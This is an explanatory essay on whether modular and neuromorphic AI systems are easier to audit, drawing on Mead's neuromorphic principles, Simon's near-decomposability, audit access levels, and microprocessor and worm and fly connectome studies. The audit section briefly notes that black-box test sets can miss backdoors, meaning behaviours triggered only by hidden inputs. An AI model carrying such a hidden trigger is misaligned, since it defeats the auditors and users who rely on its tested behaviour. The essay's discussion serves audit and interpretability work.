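# Are AI systems built from many small parts easier to audit? The evidence from neuromorphic engineering and modular networks

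## Neuromorphic design, modularity and what an audit must show

Neuromorphic engineering is the design of computing systems modeled on the nervous system. These systems, in hardware or software, compute with many small neuron-like elements. Each element holds its own memory and exchanges signals mainly with the elements it is connected to. Carver Mead and his group at the California Institute of Technology started the field in the 1980s, and its systems have since grown from a light sensor with 2,500 neurons to machines with billions.

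Ordinary dense neural networks, by contrast, are trained as a single piece, with every neuron in one layer feeding every neuron in the next and no built-in division into parts. Such a system is hard to examine. People who have to vouch for it would like to check it as engineers check an aircraft, by taking it apart, testing the pieces and reasoning from them to the whole. A system made of many small parts seems better suited to this, but whether it is depends on how much of its behaviour arises within the parts and how much from what passes between them.

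### The neuromorphic principle

The founding argument for neuromorphic engineering was about energy. A microprocessor of 1990 used about 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. Mead estimated in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) that the brain uses about 10⁻¹⁶, a billion times less. Switching one transistor took far less energy than a whole operation, so Mead traced the waste to two features of digital design. First, most of the energy went into charging the wires that carry signals around a chip rather than the transistors at their ends, which raised energy use by a factor of about 100. Second, a digital machine switched some 10,000 transistors per operation, because it reduces each transistor's behaviour to a 0 or a 1 and then has to build arithmetic from those values. Mead proposed keeping data close to where they arise and using the physics of the device to do arithmetic. For instance, currents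 that flow into a common wire add up without an adder.

Misha Mahowald's silicon retina used both remedies. Each pixel has a light sensor, and resistors connect it to its six neighbours in a hexagonal grid. The voltage at any point in the grid settles at an average of the nearby light, weighted towards the closest pixels. The pixel's output is the difference between its own light reading and that average, so a patch of even brightness produces almost no output and an edge produces a strong one. The chip has no central processor and doesn't send the picture to a separate memory and back.

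Later designers added to the original principles. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists the current ones: memory in or beside the computing element, communication by sparse all-or-nothing pulses called spikes, separate state for each neuron and each connection, learning that continues during use, and joint design of algorithm and hardware. The case for keeping data in place has grown stronger. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) put the loss from moving data around in general-purpose machines at more than a factor of 1,000.

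In a simplified spiking neural network, each neuron builds up charge from its inputs and emits a spike when the charge reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron keeps 90% of its charge from one time step to the next, gains 0.4 at each step from its inputs, and has a threshold of 1. Starting from zero, its charge rises to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, so it spikes on the third step and resets. Between spikes it sends nothing, so the neurons it connects to have no input from it to process. Both the occurrence of a spike and its timing can carry information.

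Learning can also be local, meaning that a rule changes each connection using only signals available at its two ends. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the standard example, a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron reliably fires shortly before the receiving one, and may weaken when the order is reversed. Backpropagation, the usual method for ordinary networks, instead carries an error signal from the output back through every layer. *NeuroTrain*, a survey of training methods (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026), uses a looser definition of "local" that also allows signals from within one layer. It reports that relaxing locality often improves results on hard benchmarks. So a network that runs on local signals may still have been trained by a global procedure.

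The other attraction was robustness. In 1990, a single faulty transistor or wire could ruin a typical digital chip. Mead expected an adaptive analogue system to lose a few components per square centimetre without much harm, because it would learn to ignore inputs that carried no information.

Neuromorphic systems were not designed to be easy to inspect. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists five advantages over conventional deep-learning hardware, including more efficient data transfer and learning on several timescales, but none concerns ease of inspection. The paper does say that organising a system into hierarchical levels brings "increased explainability of the processes at each level". Mead observed that the nervous system, the biological model for these designs, comes with no manual and that its blueprints and early prototypes are long gone,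 so engineers can only work backwards from the finished system.

### Small elements, local connections and one job per part

Discussions of brain-like computing often conflate three properties. A system has small elements if its smallest working parts are simple, such as transistors, neurons or single weights. It has local connections if each part exchanges signals mostly with nearby parts. It has one job per part if somebody can correctly state what each part is for. Only the third property directly affects how easily people can interpret the system, and a system can have the first two without it.

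An ordinary dense network already has small elements, since its neurons are at least as simple as those on a neuromorphic chip, but it lacks local connections. A team of AI agents is close to the opposite case, because each agent may have a clear job but is itself an enormous network.

Local connections follow from geometry as much as from thrift. Mead asked how a brain could grow larger without turning into a mass of wire. Take the shortest wire as the unit of length, let $p(L)$ be the share of a neuron's wires that have length $L$, and let $W$ be the width of a wire. The wiring of one neuron then takes up an area

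$$A = \int_{1}^{L_{\max}} W\,L\,p(L)\,dL.$$

If $p(L) = 1/L^2$, the integral comes to $W \ln L_{\max}$, and the area per neuron grows only with the logarithm of the brain's width. If long wires are much more common than that, they crowd out everything else. Mead concluded that the number of wires must fall at least as fast as the inverse square of their length. Most wires are therefore local, but under the inverse-square rule about one in a hundred is still more than a hundred times as long as the shortest.

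None of this creates modules. A module is a group of elements connected more strongly to one another than to the rest, ideally with one identifiable function. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes a typical modular system as one whose modules also interact sparsely and can work largely independently. The silicon retina has small elements and local connections but no modules, because every pixel has the same six connections and no boundary separates one group from another. People can still understand the retina because one circuit repeats at every pixel and Mahowald chose what it computes. A network that learned its weights on the same grid would have neither a repeated circuit nor a function chosen by its designer.

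Some neuromorphic principles conflict with giving each part a single job. Kudithipudi and colleagues, for example, recommend redundancy for large systems and say it lets neurons carry out several tasks at once. But Salatiello reviews simulations in which penalizing connections, or favoring short ones, led networks to divide into modules. This is a tendency of certain training set-ups, and it doesn't establish whether a person could name each module's job.

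### Basic terms for reading a network

Even a single neuron may be hard to describe in one line. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". Neuron 1 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts, in this case cats and chairs. A neuron that responded only to cats would be monosemantic.

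A network uses superposition when it stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. The benefit grows with size, because three neurons form only three pairs, but ten form 45, enough to store 45 concepts. The drawback is interference between concepts that appear together. In the toy case, a cat and a chair together make all three neurons fire, so bread also appears to be present.

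A circuit is a small set of elements and connections thought to carry out one behaviour, such as the neurons that carry the one when an arithmetic network adds 17 and 5. Ablation means switching a part off, or fixing its value, to see what changes. If silencing those neurons changes the answer from 22 to 12, they probably handle the carry. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the system itself produces its output, rather than another method that would give the same output. An explanation based on carrying would be unfaithful if the network had memorised a table of sums, even though both methods give 22.

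Ablation has a weakness that particularly affects audits of neuromorphic systems. If a design tolerates the loss of parts, removing one will often produce no change, and the auditor cannot tell from that alone whether the part was idle or another part took over its function.

### Audits and access

An audit examines whether a system meets stated requirements and is carried out by, or on behalf of, someone other than the builder. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights, the activations (the values that neurons take while the system runs) and the gradients (how the output would shift if a weight changed), and can train the system further. Outside-the-box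 access covers documents and information about process, such as training data, source code, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Some arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access. In one that is close to white-box, the auditor can run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its weights.

Dividing a system into parts helps an auditor very little if the auditor has only black-box access. Casper and colleagues point out that such an auditor cannot tell which subsystems a product contains, or test an input filter separately from the model behind it. Typical test sets also miss some failures, such as backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a hidden trigger.

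*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because its results reflect how the particular system behaves in practice and hold regardless of how the system works internally. This is true, and consistent with what Casper and colleagues argue, but a query shows only what a system does on one input. Modular design is supposed to help explain why the system does it, and for that the auditor needs access to the system's internals. Companies do not always welcome this. When lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

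### Four audit questions

Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024. The four questions below are meant for comparing architectures and are not an official standard.

1. Can an auditor locate the parts responsible for a given behaviour?
2. Can the auditor predict behaviour on new inputs?
3. Can the auditor rely on a check of one part after the parts are combined?
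4. Can the auditor reproduce the state examined?

To locate the parts responsible for a behaviour, an auditor must find a circuit and confirm its role by ablation. This requires white-box access, and success with one behaviour does not guarantee success with another.

Predicting what a system will do is a harder test of understanding than explaining its past outputs, because anyone can find an explanation that fits known results. A faithful explanation should also let an auditor predict how the system will behave on untested inputs, including rare ones that a test set leaves out.

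Modular engineering is economical because engineers can test a part separately and rely on the result. An aircraft maker, for example, tests an engine on a stand and does not repeat every test on the wing. The stand tests are no longer enough if another part can send the engine an input it never received on the stand. An audit should therefore cover the interface, meaning everything that passes between one part and the others, as well as the part itself.

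Reproducing the state of a dense network with fixed weights is nearly a formality, but a system that learns during use may change between tests. Analogue hardware adds another difficulty because its components vary. Mead reported that, under perfectly even light, Mahowald's silicon retina produced a random pattern reflecting differences between its individual transistors, no two of which were alike. A finding about one chip may therefore not hold for another of the same design. Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, counts consistent and repeatable behaviour among the main advantages of digital neuromorphic designs over analogue ones.

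### Nearly decomposable systems and the count of pairs

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic argument for examining a system part by part in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak, though not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only in aggregate. Simon used the example of a building, where the temperature within each room soon evens out while heat passes slowly between rooms through the walls. To predict one room's temperature, an observer needs to know the average temperature of the rooms next to it, but not where their warm spots are.

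Simon also expected such systems to be common, because complex things form more easily from intermediate units that are stable enough to survive disturbance on their own. Salatiello extends this idea from cells and organs to brain networks. The argument fits things that are built step by step. It gives much less reason to expect stable sub-units in a dense network, because training adjusts all the weights at once.

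Near-decomposability can reduce the number of pairs of elements an auditor has to check. A system of 1,000 elements has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs that might interact. Dividing it into ten groups of 100 puts 49,500 of those pairs within groups (4,950 in each) and 450,000 between groups. If only 1% of the pairs between groups are connected, the auditor has 49,500 + 4,500 = 54,000 pairs to check, about 11% of the original number.

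The reduction is real but too small to make an audit feasible at scale. The largest system on the timeline of Kudithipudi and colleagues has 5.2 billion neurons and therefore about 1.35 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and checking 11% of them is as infeasible as checking them all. The other half of Simon's argument, that an observer may replace an entire group with a summary of it, does help at that size.

The count also assumes that looking at pairs is enough. For example, two parts, A and B, might each output 0 or 1 equally often and independently of the other. The system might output their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree.

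| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, so the two together determine it. But the output is 1 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, so a record of A alone, however long, carries no information about the output. The same is true of B. Ablation reveals a little more. Holding A at 0 changes the output in half of all cases, which proves that A matters. But the remaining system copies B, and that is a poor description of what A was doing.

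The example extends to any number of parts. If three parts give an output of 1 whenever an odd number of them are at 1, an auditor could compare every pair with the output and find no relationship. A system of 1,000 elements has 166,167,000 triples, of which only 1,617,000 lie entirely within one of the ten groups. Sparse connections also reduce the number to check. If the 4,500 links between groups fall at random and each group has all its internal links, about 2.5 million triples are joined by direct connections, over 98% fewer than the total. That is still 47 times the number of directly connected pairs, and there are even more sets of four.

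Salatiello gives a formal definition of a modular model that leaves room for exactly this trouble. A model $f$ is modular if

$$f(x) = \phi\big(m_1(x),\, m_2(x),\, \dots,\, m_M(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the input, the $m_i$ are the modules and $\phi$ combines what they put out. Nothing in the formula limits how complicated $\phi$ may be. In the exclusive-or, both modules are trivial and everything of interest happens in $\phi$. In practice designers often choose a weighted sum, with a router to select the modules that take part. A sum is far easier to take apart, although later layers may do something intricate with the total.

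### Measuring modularity

The usual measure of how far a network's wiring falls into groups is the modularity of the physicist Mark Newman. In words, it is the fraction of connections that lie inside groups, minus the fraction that would lie there if chance alone decided which elements the connections joined, with each element keeping its number of connections. In symbols,

$$Q = \sum_{g}\left(\frac{m_g}{m} - \Big(\frac{K_g}{2m}\Big)^{2}\right).$$

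Here $m$ is the number of connections in the network, and the sum runs over the groups. For each group $g$, $m_g$ is the number of connections inside it, and $K_g$ is the number of connection ends at its elements, so a connection inside the group counts twice.

In the system of 1,000 elements, suppose again that every pair inside a group is connected. Then 49,500 of the 54,000 connections, or 91.7%, lie inside groups, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This gives a $Q$ of about 0.82. If every pair in the whole system were connected, the same division into ten groups would give a $Q$ of almost zero.

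A high $Q$ is weaker evidence of genuine groups than it seems, because local connections alone can produce one. Suppose the 1,000 elements form a ring, each connected to its two neighbours, and the ring is cut into ten arcs of 100. Of the 1,000 connections, 990 lie inside arcs, so $Q$ is 0.89. This is higher than for the system with genuine groups, even though the ring is uniform and the cuts could go anywhere. The formula also takes no account of what jobs the elements do.

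### Modules or interfaces

Some researchers expect modular design to lead fairly directly to more interpretable AI. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes specialist modules for vision, speech and language, modelled on the cortex. An engineer could inspect each module's output by itself, trace an error to its source and repair it there. People debug most other machines this way, and being able to do the same with AI is the strongest reason to want modules.

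Luthra's supporting experiment was small, using 200 short prompts from four domains and Mistral-7B, a monolithic language model. Luthra analyzed the model with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations as a short list of active features, each intended to have a recognizable meaning. One autoencoder with 1,024 features was trained on all the prompts, and four with 256 features each were trained on one domain apiece. With the single autoencoder, 55.7% of the features active for at least one of two prompts from the same domain were active for both. With the separate autoencoders, the figure was 71.1%.

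That is a sizeable gain in consistency, but its cause is unclear. Luthra attributes it to the division into domains and says the gain holds at equal size, but according to the appendix, nobody measured this overlap for a single autoencoder with 256 features. Only 6.2% of features belonged exclusively to one domain, compared with 5.0% (±1.0) under random assignment. The experiment also divided only the tool for reading the model, not the model itself. Salatiello makes a much broader case for modular AI but bases it on efficient learning and generalisation. That paper's table of the benefits four fields expect from modularity has 22 entries, and none is ease of inspection.

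Others hold that people must learn to read the interfaces between modules. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an essay from an online forum, compares two modules that work together to a customer ordering sculptures from an artist. The customer and the artist need a stable code, in which "expression on the first face" means the same thing in every order, and the essay argues that the modules need one too. It claims that anyone who deciphers this code can read every message that uses it, and can also intervene at the interface with few side effects, since the channel exists to carry messages.

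The argument presupposes that trained models contain modules. A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, part of the MySQL database, doubted this. The commenter cited a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and works well, but has no clear internal boundaries. Someone replied that the programmers' own comments divide the function into five phases, and that even its complicated conditions combine only a handful of variables each. Another commenter objected that, whether or not models contain modules, an interface with few connections is easy to draw, but a person can understand it only if what passes through it corresponds to human concepts. Nobody had shown that having few connections leads to this correspondence.

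Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, prefer building readable interfaces to discovering them. They repeat an old complaint from machine-learning engineering, that changing anything in a monolithic system changes everything. They propose a checkpoint, or "symbolic seam", at each boundary between learned modules. It accepts only data of a declared type, tests them against a versioned set of rules and logs the result. If a company's AI assistant has to follow a new approval rule, engineers update the rule set and rerun the tests at that boundary, without retraining. Schuler and colleagues concede that the seams make the declared interface checkable but do not guarantee all the reasoning downstream. In the exclusive-or example, a seam could confirm that A and B each send a valid bit, but this would not be enough to predict the output.

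Neuromorphic systems of the kind Mead described pose another problem for auditors who read the signals between parts. Each level predicts its input and passes upward only the difference between the prediction and the actual input, so no signal means the prediction was correct. A complete log of the signals is of little use without each level's predictions, which change as the level learns.

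## A microprocessor and a worm: systems whose parts are all known

Engineers know every transistor in an early microprocessor and can follow each one as it runs, and biologists have mapped almost every connection in a roundworm with 302 neurons. If small, known parts were enough to make a whole understandable, both systems should be easy to explain. An auditor who fails to explain them cannot easily blame missing information, such as secret weights or unrecorded neurons, as is often possible with other systems.

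### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 stripped the casing off the chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the simulated chip as a laboratory animal, with the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours. They applied standard neuroscience methods and compared the results with what engineers already knew about the chip.

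One such method is ablation. Jonas and Kording held each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one.

Nothing in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, so it would be wrong to call any of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor". The game is a program held in memory, and the chip fetches its instructions one at a time. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program may use. Suppose a transistor matters only when a sum overflows. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games to produce such a sum before its first frame, the transistor will look specific to that game, though testing a fourth game could show otherwise. Other programs, or later parts of these games, may need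 the 1,565 transistors that had no effect, since the test covered only the start of three programs. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed under these conditions, but a transistor's function can't be inferred from that list. Ablations in language models can be misread in the same way.

Other methods gave results that resembled findings about real brains. Jonas and Kording plotted how often transistors switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few responded strongly to particular brightness levels, much as neurons in the visual system do. None of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Their apparent response to brightness probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

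An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections did better. In the part of the chip it examined, it separated transistors that hold a value between clock ticks from those that mostly invert a signal, and it identified a group that controls access to a shared data line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how the chip computes.

Correlations between transistors were also a poor guide. A model that assumed 64 transistors worked independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch together, even though most pairs were almost uncorrelated. The problem with relying on pairs in the exclusive-or example also occurs in a real machine.

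Jonas and Kording then averaged the activity within regions of the chip and tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's future activity, a method called Granger causality. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, influence the accumulator, where results collect. In Pitfall it failed to detect the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it falsely showed communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. In a final analysis, the researchers compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals. Some of these tracked the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, which are real features of the chip but do not explain what it calculates.

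### Gates, registers and instructions

Engineers do understand the 6502, which suggests that the methods failed rather than the idea of taking the chip apart. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level". The experiments did not find these levels. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Several gates make a one-bit adder, and eight of those make an adder for whole bytes. The adder is part of an arithmetic unit, which works with the registers and the instruction decoder to carry out instructions. At each level, an engineer can describe the inputs and outputs and ignore how the level below works.

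The one-bit adder shows how much this helps. It takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and a carry $c$ from the column to its right. Its sum output is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and its carry output is 1 when at least two of them are:

$$s = a \oplus b \oplus c, \qquad c_{\text{out}} = ab + bc + ca \ \ (\text{reading} + \text{as "or"}).$$

The formula for $s$ is the three-part exclusive-or, which comparisons of pairs cannot reveal. Someone who knows that the circuit adds can describe it in one line. This knowledge doesn't make the interaction any simpler, but it lets that person name it and say where it begins and ends.

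Engineers know these levels because a small team designed them, but none of the methods recovered them from the finished chip, which limits this reply. Jonas and Kording accept that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They call for methods that look explicitly for hierarchy, and for experiments that make the chip repeat a single operation. They think neuroscientists could understand a processor, but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

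A better method might therefore succeed on the 6502 but fail on a system that has no such levels. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that the brain may be such a system, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether a hierarchical description would fit it. The same doubt applies to a trained network, because nobody designed its intermediate levels.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

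The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has one of the most complete parts lists in biology. Biologists can identify the same neurons in different worms, and they have had a wiring diagram since 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that the first version had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord. Later work has made the diagram almost complete. Even so, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

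Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested that relationship directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to one colour of light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 immobilised animals, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the activity of others in the head. They measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of those possible in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs (about 6%) were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by whatever route.

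Directly wired pairs of neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs several steps apart. But many directly wired pairs passed a separate test for having no functional connection, and some neurons responded strongly to others that should barely have affected them.

For a fuller comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the network. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimated its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from gene expression. Across all pairs of neurons, the predicted response sizes fitted the measurements with an $R^2$ below zero, which is worse than guessing the average every time. A perfect prediction would score 1. The fit improved when they adjusted the strengths and signs to match the measurements, but it remained poor.

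Part of the discrepancy comes from signals that bypass the wiring. Neurons can release small molecules, including short protein fragments called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that largely lack this kind of release. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their signals matched the wiring somewhat better.

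The clearest example is a neuron called RID. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would stay silent. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only in this way, at speeds similar to those of other connections. They make up about 4% of the functional connections, which Randi and colleagues consider a minimum because many pairs may use both routes.

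These signals can reverse what the wiring suggests. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through a synapse, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also releases neuropeptides. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) assembled a draft map of possible peptide signals from gene expression and tests of which molecules bind to which receptors. The mapped network is dense and decentralised. A list of wires therefore leaves out part of the interface between neurons, and a reader could not tell from the list that anything was missing.

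Despite the atlas, the wiring may still be a good guide to the worm's neural activity. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024) fitted a model to the same kind of data, allowing connections only where the worm has synapses. In animals left out of the fitting, the model's predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. Models with equally sparse but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that the worm lacks did not improve the predictions. In this model, signals between neurons with no direct connection pass through several other neurons.

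The two results are compatible if most signals follow wires but synapse counts are a poor measure of strength. Chemical signals like RID's still call for caution, because a model restricted to wired connections could predict the right response while wrongly routing the signal through a chain of wires. A good fit to normal worms doesn't rule out this error, but the mutant experiment can detect it.

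### Predicting activity in the fruit fly

Researchers have had more success with the wiring diagram of the fruit fly. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The team built it without recordings of neural activity. They took the connections and synapse counts from the wiring diagram, and used gene-expression data to determine whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They then trained the remaining parameters with backpropagation so that the network could estimate motion in video.

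The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, biologists know whether the cells respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion in particular directions. However, the versions examined most closely were wrong about how a cell type called Tm4 responds to brief flashes. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and chemical modulation.

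Lappalainen and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time to see which kinds the model's predictions depended on. With the right wiring but random values for the trained parameters, the model still predicted responses to light and dark, but not to the direction of motion. When it was trained on the task with only the connections between cell types, and not between individual neurons, it predicted poorly. The model needed the signs of the connections to predict responses to light and dark.

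Cell types mattered just as much. The fly's visual system repeats the same columns of cells across the eye, so the model could use one set of values for every neuron of a given type. This reduced more than a million unknowns to 734. When the team merged all the excitatory types into one, and did the same for the inhibitory and mixed types, the predictions were no better than with random parameters. Merging the four kinds of T4 cell into one type, and the four kinds of T5 into another, did not make the predictions worse, so an intermediate level helps only if it keeps the distinctions that affect the predictions.

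This may also explain part of the difference from the worm. The fly model has 64 cell types with about 700 neurons each, while a type of worm neuron is usually just one left-right pair. The fly's repeated columns provide an intermediate level of description that the worm largely lacks.

Even together, the fly's wiring and task did not determine what every cell type does. Among the 50 trained models, which all had the same wiring, the cell type T4c preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others and no direction in a third group. In the real fly it prefers upward motion, and the models that matched this had the lowest average error on the task, at 5.297. The downward group scored 5.316, less than half a percent worse. Knowing T4c's true preference was enough to choose between the groups, and it also determined the responses of two other cell types that feed into it.

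*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* similarly concludes from theory that a wiring diagram often does not determine a network's activity. According to a seminar abstract on the same theory, published by World Wide (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

Sparse wiring also makes a network's activity easier to infer. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its connections and task. The typical correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

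Simpler models can also work. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the more than 125,000 neurons of the fly's central brain and correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to extend its mouthparts towards it. Every neuron had the same properties, and the only fitted value was one constant that scaled all the connections (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The signs of the connections again came from outside the wiring diagram, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. According to the review *Connectomes* (2026), errors in those predictions carry over into the simulation.

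In September 2026 UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026) announced a wiring map that covers both the brain and the nerve cord of an adult male, so researchers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. Online demonstrations soon showed virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined those with available source code and found that most did not show a working loop from sensation to movement. In some, the behaviour came mainly from a flexible trained controller added on top of the wiring.

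In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, though no animal works this way. Realistic behaviour is therefore almost no evidence that a model has the right mechanism.

A walking model from the Janelia Research Campus, where part of the visual-system team worked, passes a harder test. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report from a neuroscience conference in November, describes how the model's developers linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that of living flies. Activating those neurons during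 forward walking made the virtual fly turn. The match in neural activity is stronger evidence than the walking itself, but outside researchers were still waiting for the developers to release the model.

### Known parts and the four audit questions

An auditor with white-box access to an artificial network is in a better position than a biologist with a wiring diagram, because the weights give the sign and strength of every connection and no chemicals drift between the neurons. The microprocessor is therefore the closer comparison, since an auditor can have all the data and still lack the levels of description needed to understand them.

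Investigators can locate the parts responsible for a behaviour in all three systems, but the result depends on how they define the behaviour. It makes sense to divide a chip into parts that add two bits, but not into parts that boot Donkey Kong. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a wiring-based model of a narrower behaviour, how flies clean their antennae. The model narrowed hundreds of neurons down to ten types that are probably critical, and the researchers then went to the laboratory to test it.

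An auditor can predict a system's behaviour on new inputs without understanding how the system works. The simulated 6502 predicts the real chip's response to any program, but only by running the program. An auditor who relies on such a copy has to try inputs one by one, and is no better able to find a rare failure than someone testing the original. If the auditor knows that a circuit adds numbers, they can predict its output for every input without testing each one.

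The byte-wide adder also shows when a check of one part remains valid after assembly. Each of its eight one-bit adders has eight possible inputs, so an engineer can cover the parts with 64 tests and then confirm that each carry reaches the next adder. Testing the whole adder exhaustively would take $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ tests, one for each combination of two eight-bit numbers and an incoming carry. The checks of the parts remain valid because only a 0 or a 1 can arrive on a carry wire, and the tests covered both.

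Digital designers get that guarantee by forcing every signal to one of two values, a practice Mead identified as a waste of energy. Neuromorphic designs that use the full physics of a transistor save the energy but lose the simple two-valued interface. The worm has no such guarantee either. A test of the synapse from neuron AFD to neuron AIY would give the wrong sign for AFD's effect on AIY.

An examined state is easy to reproduce in the simulated chip, which is deterministic, but hard to reproduce in the worm. Randi and colleagues found that the same stimulation could produce responses that differed in size, timing and even sign between animals and between trials. The added genes also made their worms move much more slowly than normal, so the atlas may not exactly describe an ordinary worm. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic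 connectivity* (2025) adds that worms can learn within a trial lasting about a minute. A map averaged over many trials is useful for finding general functions, but the connections it describes may already have changed in the animal being examined.

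## Neuromorphic chips that learn while in use

Neuromorphic chips repeat their behavior less reliably than the simulated 6502 but more reliably than the worm. Many are digital, like the 6502, but some change their own connections as they work, like the worm. If an auditor tests such a chip in January, it may be a different system by June. How much the auditor can establish depends mainly on whether the chip is digital and whether its learning is turned on.

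### From a spike to a changed synapse

The main example here is Loihi, a chip Intel introduced in 2018. It has about 130 million synapses and 128 cores, each with 1,024 neurons, according to the review *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). Each core stores the connections and current state of its neurons in its own memory.

Loihi uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which build up charge, gradually lose part of it and fire at a threshold. *In-Hardware Learning of Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2021) gives the equation as

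$$\dot{v}_i(t) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,v_i(t) + u_i(t),$$

where $v_i$ is the charge of neuron $i$, $\tau$ sets how slowly the charge leaks away, and $u_i$ is the current from incoming spikes, each multiplied by the weight of its synapse. The current fades too, so a spike goes on having an effect for a while after it arrives.

Two spikes through the same synapse can have different effects depending only on the gap between them. Suppose a neuron keeps 90% of its charge from one time step to the next, its current halves at each step, and its threshold is 1. A single spike through a synapse of weight 0.5 raises the charge to 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.755, after which it declines without reaching the threshold. If a second spike arrives one step after the first, the charge jumps to 1.2 and the neuron fires. If the second spike arrives 20 steps later, the charge peaks at about 0.87 and the neuron does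 not fire.

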